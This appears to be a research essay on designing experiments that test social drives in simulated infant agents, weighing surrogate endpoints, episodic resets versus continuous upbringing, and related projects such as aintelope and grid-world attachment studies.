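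Medical researchers often use Prentice's four criteria to check whether a short-term outcome can stand in for a long-term one. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies them to a multiple sclerosis drug, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate for lasting disability at two years. The drug has to improve both outcomes, the two have to correlate, and the drug's effect on disability has to become statistically insignificant after adjustment for relapses. The last criterion is weak because small studies find most effects insignificant, so a study of ten infants could pass it just by being small. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criteria match Prentice's definition of a surrogate only for outcomes with two possible values. A more recent guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols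 (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

A short-term measure can mislead when a treatment also affects the long-term outcome in other ways. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a part of the trial in which 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. But patients who took them had 2.5 times the risk of dying, and the trial stopped early, after an average of ten months. The drugs had affected survival in some way other than by suppressing the extra beats. Similarly, a drive that makes a simulated infant cling could raise the infant's score for reaching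 while wearing out the caregiver.

### Combining several early measurements

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction, because a treatment is less likely to bypass all of them. For infants, the calculation would use earlier childhoods that ran to the end:

index(s, x) = average Y among earlier infants with early scores s and starting traits x

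predicted effect = average index with the drive − average index without it

If the relationship is linear, the predicted effect on the adult is a weighted sum of the effects on the infant's scores. Suppose a drive raises an infant's score for reaching by 0.2 and its score for sharing toys by 0.1. If the weights estimated from earlier childhoods are 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted effect is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13.

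The prediction is correct under three assumptions. "Unconfoundedness" means that which infants get the drive is unrelated to how they would have turned out anyway, which a program can guarantee by assigning drives at random. "Surrogacy" is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measurements together. "Comparability" means that a given set of early scores leads to the same average adult outcome in the new infants as in the earlier ones.

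I worry most about the comparability assumption when the drive is new. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. People who click on informative advertisements tend to be interested in the product, but clickbait gets clicks from people who aren't. Similarly, an index learned from infants that looked at their caregiver because they wanted to play would overrate a drive that simply rewards eye contact.

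Researchers who raise some simulated infants to adulthood can test surrogacy directly, because they have the treatment, the early measurements and the final outcome for each of those infants. This isn't possible in the setting that Athey and colleagues study, where no single dataset records all three.

The index can still be biased under random assignment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden factor can affect both the early and the late outcome, and that the index then overestimates long-term effects. Lucky starting weights in an infant's network could be such a factor. An infant that learns quickly may reach for its caregiver early and also get on well with people as an adult, so the index would count benefits of fast learning as benefits of early reaching. Researchers could avoid this by estimating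 the index's weights from differences between drives instead of differences between infants, but they would need to simulate complete childhoods with many drives.

### How well surrogates have worked elsewhere

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with data from the other three. Using six quarters of early results, they came close to the effect measured over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, an index gave estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from those based on 18 months of revenue. But policies that directly maximised revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

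Surrogate estimates have a worse record in development economics. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, checked them against nine long-run randomised trials and found that they tended to be too low.

Online companies have a lot of practice at this, since they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the outcome itself.

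These successes are encouraging, but predicting a childhood is harder. Two months is about four times as long as two weeks, while 18 waking years is nearly 300 times as long as the 23 waking days of the infants with either more attentive or less attentive caregivers. Early employment is also an early version of later employment, whereas a baby that can't walk has no early version of fetching a blanket for someone who is crying.

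The exceptions at the workshop, where short-term results were misleading, also bear a worrying resemblance to social life. Facebook gave some users a feed without certain quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. These users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched harder but gradually came back less often. Both treatments gained attention at the expense of trust, and an infant that screams for every cuddle might do well for a month in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking a surrogate.

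### An invented example with a replaced caregiver

The drives and numbers in this example are invented. Each infant's score is its single estimate of how good it is to go to whichever adult is looking after it. The score starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each day's reward. The adult hugs the infant every day, whatever the infant does, so learning never stops.

Drive A gives a reward of 1 for a hug from any adult. Drive B gives that reward only for a hug from the first adult the infant met. Drive C also rewards hugs from any other adult who has spent 60 days with the infant. In a short run, each infant spends 20 days with its first caregiver, and some then spend five days with a stand-in. In a long run, a new caregiver takes over for good on day 300.

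| Drive | Day 20 | After 5 days with the stand-in | 20 days after the replacement | 120 days after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: any adult | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: first adult only | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| C: others after 60 days | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Infants with drives A and B both score 0.88 on day 20, but their final outcomes are as far apart as possible. Predicting an infant's outcome therefore requires knowing its drive as well as its day-20 score, so the score fails Prentice's criterion. No surrogate index based on that score alone could help, because it would give both drives the same prediction.

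Adding the stand-in separates A from B, but it makes C look exactly like B, although infants with drive C end up like those with drive A. To tell B from C, the test has to continue for more than 60 days after the replacement. The researchers know this because they wrote the 60 days into the drive. If trust in a new person built up through learning instead, nobody would know in advance how long the test had to be.

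### Which claims a short test can support

Whether a short test is good enough depends on the claim about the drive.

| Claim | Example | What must carry over between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Turning towards a face | The infant's weights, if it has to learn the movement |
| Effect that builds up within a relationship | Attachment to one partner | The weights and memories of both infant and partner |
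| Effect that depends on age | A preference fixed during a window | The infant's age, body, learning-rate schedule and weights |

Short episodes work well for testing claims about immediate effects. If a drive rewards the sight of a face, researchers can show a simulated infant a face, see whether it learns to turn towards it, and reset the room and the infant's memory as often as they like. The result holds only for infants of about that age and experience. An infant that turns towards faces in its first week may do so less by its second year, if it has learned that the people in its house usually want it to go to bed.

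Attachment requires the same caregiver to come back with her memory of the infant intact. Her mood also has to carry over from day to day, because if it reset at midnight, every quarrel would end by itself and the infant would never need to make up.

Claims about age need the most simulated time. A test of a developmental window that opens at six months has to start from an infant that has lived through those months, rather than a newborn whose age has been set to six months, because the window's effect depends on what the infant has already learned. A short run from that point can show what happens during the window, but testing whether a preference formed then lasts takes a long run after the window closes.

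### Crossing the drive with the resets

The most direct check needs four groups of infants, with and without the drive, raised either continuously or with resets, for the same total number of steps. All of them take the same tests as adults. If Y is the average adult score in a group, the quantity of interest is

gap = (Y with drive − Y without drive, continuous) − (Y with drive − Y without drive, reset)

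Suppose that in continuous runs, adults with the drive comfort a crying caregiver 70 percent of the time and adults without it 40 percent. With resets, the figures are 60 and 30 percent. Resets lower both rates by 10 points, but the drive adds 30 points either way. The gap between the drive's effects in the two conditions is therefore zero, and short episodes would have been enough to measure its effect correctly.

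Failing to find a gap between a drive's effect in episodes and its effect in continuous runs doesn't show that the two effects are the same. If scores vary between infants with a standard deviation of 20 points, 30 infants in each group give a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points on the gap, which is almost half the effect of the drive. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 infants in each of the four groups, or nearly a thousand lives. A team that only wants to choose between drives could use a lower standard and test whether several drives rank in the same order in episodes and in continuous runs.

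Groups trained for the same number of steps can still have different amounts of experience, and learners without resets can fail for reasons unrelated to their drives, so each group also needs a test of general ability. The learning algorithm shouldn't treat an episode boundary as the end of all future reward, because the reset groups would then be trained on a different objective. Settings tuned on episodes would also favour the reset groups, so researchers should tune each way of raising infants separately.

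A fifth and sixth group could divide the same number of steps among thousands of newborn agents, again with and without the drive. These groups would test whether many short lives can replace one long life.

### Shuffling a life

To find out whether order matters, researchers could give infants the same experiences in different orders. This is hard because an infant's experiences depend on what it does. Researchers could shuffle only the caregiver's script, so that every infant gets the same warm, busy and absent days but responds in its own way. Or they could record one infant's life and train new learners on the recording, in its original order or shuffled. Using a recording keeps the experiences identical, but the new learners never see the results of their own choices.

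Shuffling blocks of several lengths would be more informative than shuffling only single days. Researchers could divide an agent's life into days, weeks, months or years and shuffle the blocks, keeping the order within each. If shuffling weeks produces the same adults as the original order but shuffling days doesn't, episodes need to last about a week. If shuffling days makes no difference, with or without the drive, the order of days doesn't matter in that simulation.

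Shuffling can also create lives that make no sense. A caregiver may apologise on Monday for something that happens on Thursday, or become patient again overnight after months of growing tired. Adults might then turn out differently because their world was incoherent, rather than because early experience has a special effect. Comparing two coherent orders, such as warmth before neglect and neglect before warmth, avoids this problem but tests only one kind of order.

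### Branches from saved childhoods

A program can save an infant at six months, along with its caregiver and house, and start several copies from that point. In one copy the caregiver leaves for good, while in another she stays. Researchers could repeat this at one, two, four and eight years, run every copy for a month, and let some continue to adulthood. The month-long runs would be enough if the infant's or child's reaction predicted its behavior as an adult, including for drives not used to develop the prediction. If the reaction was also the same at every age, researchers could test only newborns.

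The saved file has to include the weights, the infant's memories, any stored experience the infant still trains on, and the running averages its optimizer uses. If the caregiver also learns, the file has to include the same information for the caregiver. If any of this is missing, each branch starts with a small reset that is easy to overlook.

Running 30 branches from one childhood still samples only one childhood. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between childhoods and 0.1 between branches of the same childhood. The average of 30 branches from one childhood then has a standard error of 0.20. Taking three branches from each of ten childhoods keeps the total at 30 but reduces the standard error to 0.07.

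Researchers should also keep measuring throughout each branch. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which a learner's old abilities drop sharply when its situation changes and then partly recover. Researchers who tested only once, soon after the caregiver left, could mistake this dip for a lasting change. Meinert and colleagues also recommend testing new learning at progressively later stages of life to reveal any loss of plasticity. In one set of game experiments they cite, agents trained with a method called CLEAR learned a new task about as fast late in training as they did early on.

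### One reset at a time

If the four-group experiment finds a gap, the next step is to find out which reset causes it. Researchers could reset the objects in the house, the caregiver, the infant's memory or the infant's weights, one at a time, and compare each version with a run without resets. Running each version with and without the drive makes ten groups. Testing every combination of the four resets would take 32, so it is better to start with single resets and combine only those that have an effect.

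If a reset doesn't change the drive's effect, researchers can safely use it when testing claims about that effect. For example, if resetting the objects in the house doesn't change the drive's effect on attachment but resetting the caregiver's memory halves it, researchers can keep resetting the objects but not her memory. Two resets that are harmless separately may still change the effect when used together. If the infant and the caregiver each remember their quarrels, either might be able to repair the relationship after the other forgets, but not if both forget at once.

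Some resets also have side effects. An infant whose memory is suddenly emptied may behave strangely because its network has rarely run with an empty memory, so researchers should wait a while before testing it. A weight reset takes away learning time as well as history, so to compare fairly, researchers should use a newborn that has had as much time to learn since birth as the infant has had since its reset.

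### What existing projects have run

The project closest to this plan is aintelope, which three people from Hamburg started in 2022 to work on Byrnes's proposal to reverse-engineer human social instincts. They built a toy world with a simple learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts. They wanted to show that a few instincts can shape complex behaviour, and to find out whether agents train faster with instincts than without. They also hoped to see behaviour consistent with values such as altruism or honesty. The project relied entirely on volunteers until September 2023. Its status report from early 2024 describes work on a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts and experiments on faster learning, but gives no results.

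*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), by a member of the team, describes related tests in nine small grid worlds, some of which penalise an agent for eating too much as well as too little. In one, an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets another agent reach the food. Each trial trained an agent from scratch for about a million steps, then tested it in 100 episodes of 400 steps. A simple program with handwritten rules scored 8.2 on keeping its food level steady and 48.5 on sharing, while every trained agent averaged below zero on both.

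These tests can't show whether sharing grows out of a more basic drive, because the cooperation score counts sharing directly, but two of the results are still useful. In a world where food regrows only if some of it remains, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent. Pihlakas explains that a random agent takes a while to find the food, which gives the food time to spread. Even within 400 steps, greed can lose an agent more than it gains. Pihlakas also saw agents in some cases do well in 95 percent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 percent. If a drive failed that often, a study that raised 30 infants with it would have about a one in five chance of never seeing the failure.

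aintelope's founder has since taken up a different problem. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* lists a 2026 project on finding agents inside complex systems, not on testing instincts.

Other researchers have simulated attachment itself. *Simulating Infants' Attachment* describes a grid world in which the caregiver's behaviour and the infant's temperament vary, including how much the infant prefers social rewards to others. *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* compares infants that have a built-in reward for staying close to their caregiver with infants that don't. Ordinary rewards from the caregiver and the surroundings were enough to produce behaviour resembling attachment. The built-in reward made some aspects of the infants' overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups. These results are preliminary and come from a one-dimensional world,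 but they fit those from the curious birds, which also sought company without a social drive.

That study varies the social drive but doesn't compare continuous and episodic upbringing, while the robot experiments vary the resets but include no social drive. No published study seems to have raised infants with and without the same social drive, both in episodes and without a break, and compared the adults. A precise answer would require about a thousand simulated lives. In a grid-world house that runs a million steps a second on one processor core, these would take about a month on that core, or half a day on 64 cores, plus the time for the infants' networks to learn.
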